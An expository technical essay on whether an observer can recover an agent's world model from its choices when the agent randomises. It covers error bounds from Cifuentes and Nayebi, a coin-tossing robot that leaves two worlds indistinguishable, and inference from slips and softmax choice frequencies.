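The theorem still holds under certain conditions when the agent may randomise. Two 2026 papers show how to recover an agent's world from its choices even if it chooses at random, using the either-or goals of the original proof. Cifuentes assumes a failure rate below one half on every goal, which makes the error in the recovered world shrink to zero as the goals get deeper. Nayebi assumes only that the failure rate is low on average, so some error remains however deep the goals are.

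### What a mixed choice gives away

Suppose the robot is again betting on how many of n attempts will succeed. It takes branch a, "at most k successes", with probability q, and branch b, "more than k", with probability 1 − q. Its best chances on the two branches are F and 1 − F, so a failure rate of δ requires

(1 − δ) max(F, 1 − F) ≤ qF + (1 − q)(1 − F).

This limits only an average, but the average can't be high if most of its weight is on a poor branch. Suppose branch a is the better one, and write F as ½ + ε. Cifuentes rearranges the condition to get

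q ≥ 1 − δ/2 − δ/(4ε).

If branch a is certain to succeed, ε is one half and the agent must take it with probability at least 1 − δ. If the two branches are nearly equal, ε is close to zero, the right-hand side is negative, and q can be anything. In between, the agent has to favour branch a, in the sense of taking it more than half the time, once

ε > δ / (2(1 − δ)).

The same holds for branch b when it is the better one. For δ = 0.2 the threshold is 0.125, so the agent must favour branch a when F is above 0.625 and branch b when F is below 0.375. With p = 0.35 and n = 20, as before, this gives:

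| k | F (branch a) | Permitted values of q | Branch the agent must favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.245 | at most 0.30 | b |
| 6 | 0.417 | at most 0.70 | either |
| 7 | 0.601 | at least 0.40 | either |
| 8 | 0.762 | at least 0.71 | a |

A deterministic agent with the same failure rate had to take branch b at k = 6 and branch a at k = 7. A stochastic agent can favour either branch at each of these values, so it could favour a at 6 and go back to b at 7.

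Cifuentes therefore looks for the last cut-off at which the agent gives branch b at least as much probability as branch a. If this cut-off is x, the estimate of p is x/n. Here x can be 5, 6 or 7, so the estimate can be 0.25, 0.30 or 0.35. (Richens and colleagues divide the first cut-off at which the agent takes branch a by n, which is one step higher. The difference of 1/n stops mattering when n is large.)

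### How much accuracy is lost?

At cut-off x the agent doesn't favour branch a, so branch b can't be too unlikely to win. At x + 1 it does favour branch a, so branch a can't be too unlikely to win either. In both cases the chance of winning is at least

α = (1 − 2δ) / (2(1 − δ)),

which is 0.375 for δ = 0.2. So x can't lie far out in either tail of the distribution of successes. To turn this into an error bound, Cifuentes uses a Bernstein inequality, which says that the probability of a large deviation from the mean falls exponentially. With L = log(1/α) = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)), the result is

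error ≤ √( 2p(1 − p)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n.

Again, n is the number of attempts. For any fixed δ below one half, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as it does for deterministic agents. In the example with 20 attempts, the bound is 0.23, although we have just seen that the error can't exceed 0.10.

Larger numbers make it easier to see how much randomness increases the error. For p = 0.5 and 1,000 attempts, the table compares the bounds from the two theorems with the largest errors that agents could cause. These errors are calculated directly from the binomial distribution, using the first cut-off at which each kind of agent favours branch a.

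| | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic agent, proved bound | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| Stochastic agent, proved bound | 0.024 | 0.048 |
| Deterministic agent, largest possible error | 0.002 | 0.007 |
| Stochastic agent, largest possible error | 0.005 | 0.033 |

An observer can infer less about p from an agent that randomises, especially when the agent is allowed to fail often. But even at δ = 0.49, the observer can place p between about 0.47 and 0.53. The bound grows slowly as δ approaches one half, reaching only 0.072 at δ = 0.4999. At one half there is no guarantee, because an agent that tosses a fair coin at every cut-off meets the standard.

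Cifuentes compares this loss of accuracy with the way randomised algorithms often require less insight than deterministic ones. For example, the Miller–Rabin test uses random trials and fairly elementary number theory to tell whether a number is prime, while the deterministic AKS algorithm relies on deeper facts about polynomials.

The comparison is only partly apt. Repeating the Miller–Rabin test makes its chance of error as small as we like, so randomness does substitute for insight there. But on an either-or goal, a coin toss never gives the agent a better chance of success than choosing the better branch. It only lets the agent use its permitted failures to make up for not knowing which branch is better.

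### Randomising at most doubles the failure rate

There is a shorter way to see why the theorem survives. The agent's chance of success has to be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance on branch b, so

qF + (1 − q)(1 − F) ≥ (1 − δ)(1 − F).

Subtracting (1 − q)(1 − F) from both sides leaves qF ≥ (q − δ)(1 − F), and dividing by q gives

F ≥ (1 − δ/q)(1 − F).

For a deterministic agent that takes branch a, the inequality was F ≥ (1 − δ)(1 − F). So a branch that the agent takes with probability q satisfies the same inequality with δ/q in place of δ. If the agent favours the branch, q is at least one half, so δ/q is at most 2δ.

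An observer can therefore record which branch the agent favours at each cut-off and treat the record as the choices of a deterministic agent with twice the failure rate. In the example, a deterministic agent with δ = 0.4 could switch at the same cut-offs as our stochastic agent with δ = 0.2. Substituting 2δ for δ in the deterministic limit, (1 − δ)/(2 − δ), also gives the α in Cifuentes's proof.

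The rest of the original proof then works without further changes, and gives

error ≤ √( p(1 − p) / (n(1 − 2δ)) ).

For p = 0.5 and 1,000 attempts, this bound is 0.020 at δ = 0.2, slightly better than the 0.024 in the table. At δ = 0.49 it is 0.112, much worse than 0.048. The bounds differ because the original proof uses Chebyshev's inequality for the tails. That inequality is weak far from the mean, where an agent that may fail almost half the time can switch. An observer can use whichever bound is smaller, and in this example the two are equal at δ of about 0.35.

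The factor of two cannot be improved for a choice between two branches. When the robot tossed a coin between left and right, its failure rate was 5%, and the observer could infer only that the smaller probability was at least 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9 times the larger. With three branches, the agent's most likely choice might have a probability of only one third, and the failure rate could triple. Goals with two branches are therefore best for observing a stochastic agent.

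We can also learn from the branch that the agent takes less often. If δ is 0.2 and the agent takes branch a 30% of the time, then δ/q is two thirds and F must be at least a quarter. We learn nothing from a branch by itself only if the agent takes it with probability δ or less. For example, an agent with a failure rate of 5% could take a hopeless branch one time in twenty.

The same argument should extend other results from deterministic to stochastic agents. Lu and colleagues name stochastic agents as the immediate next step for their method of certifying one transition at a time. They suggest replacing the observer's search for a sharp switch with tests based on likelihoods or on how often the agent visits each state and action. But as before, the observer in their proof watches the agent choose between two branches, here "exactly r successes" and "exactly r + 1", and infers that the chosen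 branch is at least (1 − δ) times as likely to succeed as the other. For a stochastic agent we can use the branch it favours and replace δ with 2δ. Their theorem needs a failure rate below one half, so the stochastic version would need one below one quarter.

For a deterministic agent, their error bound is

1/(2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δp(1 − p)/(1 − 2δ).

With p = 0.5, 1,000 attempts and a failure rate of 5%, this comes to about 0.014, and doubling the failure rate raises it to about 0.032. The second term in the bound doesn't depend on n, so deeper goals can't remove it, even for a deterministic agent. This is because "exactly r" and "exactly r + 1" are almost equally likely when r is near np. If p is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, an agent can switch as early as r = 0.444n, however large n is. By contrast, the probabilities of "at most k" and "more than k" become very unequal as n grows, unless k is close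 to np.

### Agents that are competent on average

All these results require the agent to meet its standard on every goal the observer uses, and the agents that Richens and colleagues trained did not. Nayebi has proved a theorem that allows agents to randomise and requires them to be competent only on average.

In the theorem, each either-or goal is defined by a starting state, an action, a next state and a cut-off k, all drawn uniformly at random. The agent's shortfall on a goal is the fraction by which its chance of success falls below the best possible. The only measure of competence the theorem needs is the average shortfall over these goals, δ̄.

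A lemma connects the shortfall to the agent's choice. Let w be the probability that the agent takes the worse branch, and let m be the distance between F and one half. The better branch succeeds with probability ½ + m and the worse one with probability ½ − m, so each time the agent takes the worse branch it gives up 2m. Its shortfall is therefore at least

w × 2m/(½ + m) = w × 4m/(1 + 2m).

At k = 8 in our example, m is 0.262. With a shortfall of 0.2, w can be at most 0.29, which agrees with the minimum of 0.71 for q in the table. Cifuentes uses the same arithmetic up to this point. Nayebi then adds up w over all the cut-offs instead of asking when w must be below one half.

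The estimate also uses the agent's probabilities instead of its favourites. At each cut-off, the observer notes the probability 1 − q that the agent takes branch b. The sum of these is the number of cut-offs at which we should expect the agent to bet on "more than k". For an optimal agent this is the median number of successes, except where there is a tie. The estimate is

p̂ = (sum of (1 − q) over k = 0, …, n, minus ½) / n,

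moved to 0 or 1 if it falls outside that range.

In our example, an optimal agent bets on branch b at the seven cut-offs from 0 to 6, which gives an estimate of (7 − ½)/20, or 0.325. An agent that randomises might instead take branch a with probability 0.1 up to k = 5, 0.4 at k = 6, 0.6 at k = 7 and 0.9 from k = 8. Its probabilities of taking branch b sum to 7.7, so the estimate is (7.7 − ½)/20, or 0.36.

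To bound the error, Nayebi picks a margin γ between 0 and ½ and divides the cut-offs into two groups. In the first group, F is within γ of one half. The agent's choices there may be entirely wrong, but the two branches are nearly equal, so the worse one is only slightly worse. There are few such cut-offs because F passes quickly from near 0 to near 1 when n is large. By Chebyshev's inequality, their number is at most about 2t standard deviations, where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)).

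In the second group the branches are further apart, so w is at most the shortfall divided by c, where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). Adding the two groups and dividing by n gives

average error ≤ 2t × (average of √(p(1 − p)/n)) + δ̄/c + a term of order 1/n.

We can choose γ to make the bound as small as possible. A larger γ brings c closer to 1 but increases t. For transitions with p = 0.5 and 1,000 attempts, and leaving out the last term, the best γ gives a bound of about 0.065 if δ̄ is 0.01 and about 0.32 if δ̄ is 0.2. These bounds are much weaker than those for agents that meet the standard on every goal.

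### Why part of the error stays

The first and last terms of the bound shrink as n grows, but δ̄/c doesn't, and no estimate could avoid a term of this kind.

To see why, suppose p is either 0.45 or 0.55, and the robot bets as an optimal agent would if p were 0.5. With very many attempts, it almost always succeeds at nearly all cut-offs outside the range from 0.45n to 0.55n. If p is 0.45, the robot makes the wrong bet at cut-offs between 0.45n and 0.5n, and almost always fails there. These are 5% of all cut-offs, so its average failure rate on these goals is about 5%. If p is 0.55, it makes the same number of mistakes between 0.5n and 0.55n. The robot makes identical choices in both worlds, so the observer has to give the same estimate in both, and that estimate is wrong by at least 0.05 in one of them.

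In general, an observer who knows only the average failure rate can't guarantee an error below about δ̄. The bound approaches δ̄ as n grows, because we can then let γ approach one half, which makes c approach 1.

This robot fails nearly every time between 0.45n and 0.5n. An agent can't do that if it meets a worst-case standard that requires a failure rate below one half on every goal. This is why the error in Cifuentes's theorem can shrink to zero.

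The two ways of estimating p also respond differently to randomness. Suppose p is 0.1 and the agent takes the worse branch 5% of the time at every cut-off. With many attempts, summing its probabilities gives an estimate of about 0.14, because there are nine times as many cut-offs above np as below it, so the errors don't cancel. Counting the cut-offs at which the agent favours branch b gives 0.1, because its favourite is right at every cut-off. But if the agent tosses a fair coin at every cut-off in a band next to np, counting could be off by the width of the whole band, while the sum would be off by only half as much.

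### What an average can conceal

A further difficulty is that averaging over transitions can give a low failure rate to an agent that knows nothing about its world. For any state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1, so in an environment with 20 states the average transition probability is 1/20. An agent that always bets on "at most k successes" is wrong at roughly a fraction p of the cut-offs for a transition with probability p. Its average failure rate over the whole collection of goals is therefore about 5%.

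The theorem still holds for this agent. The observer estimates every transition probability as zero, and the average error is also about 5%. Here, a failure rate of 5% isn't evidence of competence, even though it sounds low. With 1,000 states, the same agent would have an average failure rate of about 0.1%. So δ̄ must be well below one divided by the number of states for the theorem to show that the agent has a model. Nayebi's theorems about agents that can't see the full state rule out evaluations that a constant bet can pass, but the theorem discussed here has no such condition.

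We can also infer little about any particular transition from a low average, because an agent could have one while being perfect on most transitions and very bad on the few that matter. The worst-case theorem reaches a much stronger conclusion, which covers every transition separately, but it needs a much stronger assumption.

Both theorems assume that the agent is competent. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can't check this, because working out how well the best possible policy does requires knowing p. Lu and colleagues consider an observer who simply assumes competence. They prove that if an agent falls short of the standard on a set of goals in the real world, the same choices would meet it in another possible world, where at least one transition probability differs from the real one. Their method needs the true probability, or a good estimate of it, to decide which transitions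 to certify.

Neither theorem lets us recover everything we might want to know about how the world works. Transition probabilities give the chance of each next state after an action, but they don't always determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Nayebi gives an example with two actions, 0 and 1, and two possible next states with the same labels. In one world, a hidden coin toss decides the next state and the action makes no difference. In the other, the next state has the opposite label to the action if the coin lands heads, and the same label if it lands tails. The transition probabilities are identical because, in both worlds, either action leads to each state half the time. Suppose the agent took action 0 and ended up in state 1. If it had taken action 1, it would still have ended up in state 1 in the first world, but in state 0 in the second. This limit applies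 even to a perfect agent that never randomises.

### When the observer sees only actions

So far we have assumed that the observer knows q. This is realistic if the agent is a neural network that outputs a probability for each action and the observer can run it. Otherwise the observer has to estimate q by posing the same goal repeatedly and counting the agent's choices. Each draw takes little time, because the observer needs to see only the agent's first action, not all n attempts.

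Mistaking which branch the agent favours does little harm when the two are nearly tied, so the observer doesn't need the enormous number of draws it takes to tell 50.1% from 49.9%. Suppose the observer is confident only that the branch it records has a probability of at least 0.4. By the inequality above, this branch still obeys the deterministic inequality with δ/0.4 in place of δ, which multiplies the failure rate by 2.5 instead of 2.

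Richens and colleagues point out that the observer can use a binary search instead of testing every cut-off. The search starts at a middle value of k, moves up if the agent favours branch b and down if it favours branch a, and halves the range each time. For 1,000 attempts, it tests at most ten cut-offs. A stochastic agent may switch back and forth several times, but the argument works at any pair of neighbouring cut-offs where the recorded favourite changes from b to a.

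By Hoeffding's inequality, if the true probability of a branch is below ½ − η, the chance that it wins a majority of N independent draws is at most exp(−2Nη²). To be 95% sure that this doesn't happen at any of ten cut-offs, the observer needs

N ≥ log(200) / (2η²).

With η = 0.1, this is 265 draws at each cut-off, or 2,650 in total for one transition probability. If p is 0.5 and δ is 0.2, the Chebyshev bound rises from 0.020 to 0.022, so being unable to read q loosens the observer's bound only slightly.

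The number of draws needed rises steeply as δ approaches one half. The inequality is informative only if δ/(½ − η) is below 1, so η must be smaller than ½ − δ. At δ = 0.49, taking η = 0.005 would require about 106,000 draws at each cut-off.

Estimating the sum of probabilities takes fewer draws. The observer can pose the goal once at each of the 1,001 cut-offs and count how often the agent takes branch b. Each choice is a noisy measurement of 1 − q, but the noise largely averages out over so many cut-offs. The standard error is at most about 1/(2√n), or 0.016, and it is smaller if the agent is decisive at most of the cut-offs. This is less than the first term of the bound on the average error, which is at least about 0.032 for p = 0.5.

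These figures assume that the draws are independent and that q stays the same, so the agent has to face the goal with the same history each time. If it remembers being asked before, its history has changed and its policy may give a different q. If every copy of the agent starts from the same random seed, all 265 answers will be the same, and an observer could mistake a single random draw for the choice of a deterministic agent.

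## How much randomness hides the world from an observer?

If a stochastic agent's failure rate is below one half, an observer can recover its world as precisely as they like by posing deep enough goals. At one half, the observer can still narrow the possibilities to two worlds, but no choice of goals lets them tell from the agent's policy which one is real.

### What a single mixture reveals

Suppose the observer knows q, the probability that the robot takes branch a on some either-or goal. As before, F must be at least (1 − δ/q)(1 − F). Solving for F gives a lower limit, F ≥ (q − δ)/(2q − δ), which is informative if q is above δ. Swapping the branches gives an upper limit,

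F ≤ (1 − q) / (2 − δ − 2q).

which is informative if q is below 1 − δ. For δ = 0.2, the limits are:

| q | F is at least | F is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 0.556 |
| 0.25 | 0.167 | 0.577 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| 0.75 | 0.423 | 0.833 |
| 1 | 0.444 | no limit |

A fair coin toss gives the narrowest range for p. A robot that may fall at most 20% short can toss a coin only when the two branches are nearly tied. If it tosses one at k = 500 with 1,000 attempts, p must lie between about 0.495 and 0.506. If it always took branch b at that k, we would know only that p is at least about 0.498.

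A higher failure rate weakens both limits on F. Both disappear only when q lies between 1 − δ and δ, which is impossible until δ reaches one half. At δ = 0.5, only a fair coin toss leaves F unlimited, and q = 0.25, for example, still implies that F is at most 0.75. At δ = 0.6, every q from 0.4 to 0.6 leaves F unlimited.

### Would richer goals help?

Cifuentes attributes the limit at one half to the proof's use of two-branch goals, where an agent can toss a fair coin every time. Perhaps other goals would improve on that limit.

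Nayebi describes a related problem that richer goals do solve. Suppose an agent that can't see the full state has to bet for or against an event. A perfect bettor backs the event whether its probability is 0.6 or 0.9, so the bet doesn't distinguish these cases. Nayebi proves that two worlds can have different probabilities but the same best bet on every such event. Letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning solves this problem. If a perfect agent prefers the event to a lottery that wins 75% of the time, the event's probability can't be 0.6. With K evenly spaced lotteries, the average squared error of the recovered probabilities is at most 2δ̄ + 1/(4K²), where δ̄ is now the agent's average shortfall on these choices. The bound also holds for stochastic agents.

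We can try offering the robot more than two bets. Suppose it makes 1,000 attempts and has to bet on whether the number of successes will fall in the range 0–99, 100–199, and so on up to 900–1,000. It can place its bet with its first four moves, since two actions allow 16 sequences of four. If p is 0.35, the range 300–399 wins with probability 0.999, so a robot with a failure rate of one half has to choose that range about half the time. A robot that picks one of the ten ranges at random succeeds only one time in ten, so its failure rate is too high.

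No more than two ranges can each have a probability of one half, so the observer can narrow p down to two of the ten ranges. Goals with two branches can't guarantee this at the same failure rate. (If p is close to the border between two ranges, they may share the required probability, and we can count them as one.) Deeper goals allow narrower ranges. Can any goal eliminate the wrong one of the two remaining candidates?

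### One coin, two worlds

Take any two worlds with the same states and actions, and a robot that has a best policy for each. For each goal, the robot tosses a fair coin and follows the first world's policy on heads and the second world's on tails.

In the first world, the robot has the best possible chance of success whenever the coin lands heads, so it succeeds at least half as often as the best policy even if it always fails on tails. The same is true in the second world with heads and tails swapped. The robot therefore has a failure rate of at most one half in both worlds on every goal, whatever its depth or number of branches.

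For example, suppose p_L is 0.9 and p_R is 0.1 in the first world, and the reverse in the second. If the goal is to reach either end and be back in the middle on the next step, the best policy succeeds with probability 0.9 and the coin-tossing robot with probability 0.5, so the robot's failure rate is about 44%. If the goal is to do this five times in a row, the best policy succeeds with probability 0.590 and the robot with probability 0.295, so the robot's failure rate is almost exactly one half.

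The robot's policy is the same in both worlds, so any procedure that uses only the policy must return the same estimate of p_R in both. This estimate is wrong by at least 0.4 in one of them. Therefore, no choice of goals can remove the limit at one half.

Cifuentes and Nayebi don't consider this robot. The closest published case is a controller in Raskin and Sankur's *Multiple-Environment Markov Decision Processes* (2014) that must do well in several known environments without knowing which one it is in. They give the example of a treatment plan that has to work for two populations of patients whom doctors can't tell apart. In their simplest case, the controller can reach its target half the time in both environments only by randomising between two actions. They don't ask what an observer could infer from such a controller.

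A controller that can experiment first may not need to randomise. *The Value Problem for Multiple-Environment MDPs with Parity Objective* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a player who has to name the card missing from a deck. The player may look at the top card and reshuffle as often as they like, so they can wait until 51 different cards have appeared and then name the other one. Chatterjee and colleagues prove that deterministic strategies are enough if the player can get as close as they like to certain success in every environment. Otherwise, the player may have to randomise. Either-or goals can require this because the robot has to guess on its first move, before it can learn anything.

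### Tossing the coin one step at a time

The argument has a gap because a policy can depend only on the goal and the history so far, but our robot also relies on an earlier coin toss, which isn't part of the history.

Kuhn's theorem, a result in game theory from 1953, closes this gap. It applies to players who remember everything they have seen and done. If such a player picks a complete plan at random and follows it, some policy that randomises step by step produces every history with the same probability. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, give the formula. After history h, the probability of action a is

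(total probability of the plans that fit h and choose a next) / (total probability of the plans that fit h).

A plan fits h if it would have chosen all the actions that the player took in h.

The robot has two plans for each goal. As long as they agree, it does what both prescribe. The first time they disagree, it picks each action with probability one half. From then on, only one plan fits the robot's past actions, so it follows that plan with certainty. If it had three equally likely plans, two of which began with "left", it would go left with probability two thirds. After going left, it would follow each of those two plans with probability one half when they first disagreed.

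The transition probabilities don't appear in the formula because they have the same effect on every plan that fits h. The same step-by-step policy therefore works in both worlds, as the argument requires.

Kuhn's theorem assumes unlimited memory, but the robot doesn't need it. Main and Randour prove that an agent with finite memory can imitate an initial random choice among finitely many plans that themselves need only finite memory. It may need exponentially more memory than the original agent. (The reverse isn't always possible. An agent with finite memory that randomises only at the start can't always imitate one that tosses a coin at every step.)

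### More worlds

With three possible worlds, the robot can pick one of three policies at random, and in each world it succeeds at least a third as often as that world's best policy. The construction works for m worlds once the failure rate δ reaches 1 − 1/m, so at δ = 0.9, ten worlds can share a policy.

The bets on ranges show that an observer never has to consider more than 1/(1 − δ) candidates. With enough attempts, the robot must choose the correct range with probability at least about 1 − δ. The probabilities of choosing each range add up to at most 1, so at most 1/(1 − δ) ranges can have a probability that high. When δ is below one half, this limit is less than 2, so only one candidate is left, which agrees with Cifuentes's theorem.

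To recover several transition probabilities, the observer should ask about them together. In our example, separate goals would show that p_L and p_R are each 0.9 or 0.1, which leaves four combinations. A goal with one branch for each combination of ranges would show that the robot puts half its probability on (0.9, 0.1) and half on (0.1, 0.9), which leaves only two.

The coin also has to be fair. Suppose the robot follows the first world's policy 60% of the time. On deep goals, its failure rate approaches 40% in the first world and 60% in the second. An observer who knows that the failure rate is at most 45% can conclude that the robot is in the first world. Without that knowledge, the observer can tell only which world's policy the robot follows more often.

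### Why we can't simply remove the coin

A deterministic agent can't meet the standard in both worlds, even if the allowed failure rate δ is 0.99. When an either-or goal is deep enough, the branch the agent picks almost never succeeds in one of the worlds. This is why the theorem of Richens and colleagues holds for any δ below 1.

To apply their result to the coin-tossing robot, we could first derandomise it by keeping whichever of its two policies works better. Whoever chooses the policy must already know which world the robot is in, because the first policy works better in the first world and the second works better in the second.

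We could instead toss the coin once and use the result for every goal. The robot would then be deterministic, and the observer could recover a precise model from it, but that model would describe the wrong world if the coin had landed the wrong way.

### Does the coin-tossing robot contain a world model?

Richens and colleagues say both that the agent's policy encodes a world model and that an observer can identify the model from the policy. Both claims hold for the deterministic agents in their theorem, but only the first holds for the coin-tossing robot. Its policy contains an accurate model of its world, and an observer can recover that model to any precision. But the observer also recovers an equally precise model of a different world, and cannot tell from the policy which of the two describes the robot's world.

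By the theorem's definition, the robot has no world model, because its policy doesn't determine a single estimate with a small error. But the robot must still have a great deal of correct information, because it couldn't otherwise succeed half as often as the best policy on every goal.

Looking inside the robot wouldn't necessarily reveal the label, because the same machine would do just as well in the other world. But a robot that knew which world it was in could still toss the coin. Its policy would be the same, though its memory might contain the label.

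If the observer wants p_L and p_R to the nearest 0.01, there are about 10,000 possible worlds, and picking out one takes about 13.3 bits of information. The coin-tossing robot's policy provides all but one of these bits. In general, on deep enough goals, at most log₂(1/(1 − δ)) bits are missing, where δ is the agent's failure rate. That is about 3.3 bits at a failure rate of 0.9. Cifuentes writes that a stochastic agent can trade off learning its environment against acting at random. Each halving of the agent's success rate allows one more bit to be missing.

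Finding the label can take only a few attempts, because the external check that Lu and colleagues call for can be very rough in our example. If the observer makes five attempts at a move whose chance of success is either 0.1 or 0.9, the majority result identifies the right world more than 99% of the time. The observer would need nearly 400 attempts to estimate an unknown probability near 0.1 or 0.9 to within 0.03 with 95% confidence.

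With more worlds, the label carries more of the information. At a failure rate of 0.9999, a robot could choose at random among policies for all 10,000 possible worlds. It would still contain a correct model, but only in the sense that a shelf holding every possible map contains the right one. All 13.3 bits needed to identify the actual world would be missing.

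## What follows if the randomness is error?

The theorems so far limit how often an agent fails but assume nothing about why. An observer who knows how an agent's mistakes arise can learn more from its choices, sometimes more than from the choices of an agent that makes no mistakes. How much the observer learns depends on whether the chance of a mistake varies with how much the agent would lose by it.

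### Slips

Suppose the robot knows which branch of an either-or goal is better and intends to take it, but one time in ten it slips and chooses its first move by tossing a fair coin. Half of these tosses pick the branch it intended anyway, so it takes the wrong branch 5% of the time.

How much a slip raises the failure rate depends on the goal. By Nayebi's lemma linking wrong bets to failures, this robot has a failure rate of 5% if one branch is certain to win, about 1.4% if the branches win with probabilities 0.417 and 0.583, and zero if they are tied. In general, slips at a rate of ε add at most ε/2 to the failure rate on an either-or goal.

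An observer who knows ε can undo the slips. If the robot takes branch a with probability q, it intends to take it with probability

(q − ε/2) / (1 − ε).

When ε is 0.1, a robot that is deterministic apart from its slips takes branch a either 95% or 5% of the time. If it takes branch a 40% of the time, it must also be randomising for some other reason.

If the robot's failure rate is δ with slips included, its intended choices have a failure rate of at most δ/(1 − ε). For example, if δ is 0.7 and ε is 0.2, this bound is 0.875. The original theorem covers deterministic agents with any failure rate below 1, so the observer can still recover the robot's world if the robot's intended choices are deterministic. The limit at one half doesn't apply because this robot takes one branch 90% of the time.

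Slips do more damage when later actions matter. If a goal requires 20 correct actions in a row, a robot that takes the wrong action 5% of the time succeeds only 36% of the time. Either-or goals avoid this problem because only the first action matters.

The slips contain no information about the world, because their rate does not depend on p. At best, the observer learns what they would have learned from the same robot without slips.

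### Errors that become rarer as they become costlier

Under softmax choice, also called Luce choice or quantal response, an agent is more likely to make a mistake when the mistake costs little. If branches a and b have values v_a and v_b, the odds of taking b are

P(b) / P(a) = exp(β(v_b − v_a)).

The sensitivity β sets how strongly the agent responds to value. At β = 0 it picks either branch with equal probability, and as β grows it gets closer to always taking the better one. The log-odds of choosing one branch over the other equal β times the difference in their values.

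Suppose the robot makes one attempt at a move that succeeds with probability p, and the cut-off k is 0. Branch a wins if the move fails, which has probability 1 − p, and branch b wins if it succeeds, which has probability p. If a branch's value is its chance of winning, the log-odds of choosing b over a are β(2p − 1).

Let β be 4 and p be 0.35. The log-odds are 4 × (−0.3) = −1.2, so the robot takes branch b about 23% of the time. An observer who knows β and this frequency can work backwards:

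p = ½ + (log-odds) / (2β) = ½ − 1.2/8 = 0.35.

The answer is exact and comes from a single attempt. An optimal deterministic robot would always take branch a, which shows only that p is below one half. The noisy robot reveals more because how often it errs shows how much better one branch is than the other.

The observer needs the error model to get this far. A robot with β = 4 that knows the true probabilities has a failure rate of at most about 11% on any either-or goal. Someone who knew only that figure and the 23% could place p between about 0.34 and 0.54. (For any β above zero, such a robot's failure rate stays below one half, so the guarantees that need no error model still apply on deeper goals.)

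*Human irrationality* (2021) found a similar effect in inferring rewards. In all three of its environments, some kinds of irrational behaviour revealed a person's reward better than rational behaviour did, provided that the observer modelled the irrationality correctly. In its example, a short-sighted person's actions change with the reward in a situation where a rational person would do the same thing regardless.

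### How much noise helps?

In practice, the observer has to estimate the 23% by posing the goal repeatedly. The table shows roughly how many independent choices they need to estimate p with a standard error of 0.01, when p is 0.35 and they already know β.

| β | How often the robot takes branch b | Choices needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 10,200 |
| 4 | 23% | 880 |
| 8 | 8% | 510 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 2,500 |

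A robot's preferences are hard to detect if its sensitivity is low, because it chooses almost at random. If its sensitivity is high, it makes too few mistakes for the observer to measure their rate. At β = 40, for example, it would take branch b only about six times in a million.

Trying the move directly would take about 2,300 attempts to reach the same precision. Watching the robot at β = 4 or 8 is quicker because each choice draws on what the robot already knows.

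Deeper goals help here too, though they are no longer essential. With 20 attempts and a cut-off of 6, a small change in p has a much larger effect on the chance of winning each branch, so at β = 4 the observer needs only about 50 choices.

### Calibrating the sensitivity

An observer who doesn't know β can learn little about p from log-odds of −1.2, which fit p = 0.35 with β = 4, p = 0.2 with β = 2, and p = 0 with β = 1.2.

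A bet with a known answer solves this. Suppose the robot again makes one attempt, but the cut-off is 1. Branch a is now a bet on at most one success, so it can't lose. The log-odds of b over a are −β, and the observer can calculate β from them without knowing anything about the environment.

At β = 4, the robot takes the hopeless branch only 1.8% of the time, so measuring β this way is slow. It is faster to use a bet whose two sides are closer in value. Suppose the observer has already found that a different move succeeds 20% of the time. If the robot bets on success 8.3% of the time, the log-odds are −2.4 and the difference in value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so β is −2.4 / −0.6 = 4.

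Several bets with known chances can also test whether softmax is the right error model. A robot with β = 4 takes the worse branch 31% of the time when the branches' chances of winning are 0.6 and 0.4, but only 4% of the time when they are 0.9 and 0.1. A robot that slips takes the worse branch equally often in both cases. A robot that takes each branch as often as that branch wins takes the worse one 40% and 10% of the time, and no single β gives both rates.

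### Differences without levels

Softmax choices depend only on differences in value, so adding the same amount to the value of every action leaves the choices unchanged. In the example, the difference between the two branches' chances was enough to determine both, because the chances add up to 1.

Most choices aren't like this. For example, the robot's goal might be to reach either end and be back in the middle on the next step. Going left succeeds with probability p_L and going right with probability p_R. If the robot picks a direction by softmax and sticks with it, the log-odds of left over right are β(p_L − p_R). With β = 4, p_L = 0.72 and p_R = 0.8, it goes left 42% of the time. The observer learns that p_R is 0.08 higher than p_L, which is more than a ranking, but can't determine the probabilities themselves, which could equally be 0.12 and 0.2.

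A lottery like Nayebi's determines the levels of p_L and p_R. If the lottery wins half the time, the log-odds of the agent choosing left over the lottery are β(p_L − 0.5), which gives p_L and therefore p_R.

### Inferring what people believe

Economists have long inferred values from choice frequencies. In *Conditional Choice Probabilities and the Estimation of Dynamic Models*, Hotz and Miller (1993) consider a person who chooses repeatedly among a few actions. Each action has a payoff that the economist can model and a random component that only the person sees. They prove that if the economist knows the distribution of the random components, the choice probabilities determine the differences in value between the actions. If that distribution is type I extreme value, a standard choice, the person's choices follow the softmax rule and the log-odds give these differences.

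The same choice frequencies can therefore come from someone who makes no mistakes but has reasons the observer can't see, and the inversion works in either case.

Hotz and Miller used their method to estimate couples' preferences from their decisions about contraception and sterilisation. The method greatly reduced the computation needed. An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic Decisions under Subjective Expectations*, also infer people's beliefs about how their circumstances will change, without assuming that these beliefs are accurate.

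In one version of An and colleagues' method, people make decisions over a limited number of years. Their beliefs and immediate payoffs stay the same, but the value of the future changes as the end approaches. An and colleagues compare the log-odds of choosing one action over another in successive years. The immediate payoffs cancel, leaving changes in the value of the future, weighted by the person's beliefs about where each action leads. With enough years of data, they can calculate those beliefs with a formula.

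Choices show only how beliefs differ between actions and between states. To recover the beliefs themselves with the formula, An and colleagues must already know what people believe about the effect of one action in one state. They also assume that they know the discount factor and the distribution of the random components.

They applied the approach to American data on whether married women work. Low-income households appeared to overestimate their chance of moving to a higher income. In a simulation where everyone had accurate expectations, women in low- and middle-income households worked more and those in high-income households worked less.

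These methods recover the probabilities that people act on, which may be wrong. If the robot believed that p was 0.35 when it was really 0.55, it would still take branch b 23% of the time, and the observer would still calculate 0.35. The observer can infer the robot's model from its softmax choices, but can only tell that the model is accurate from the robot's success.

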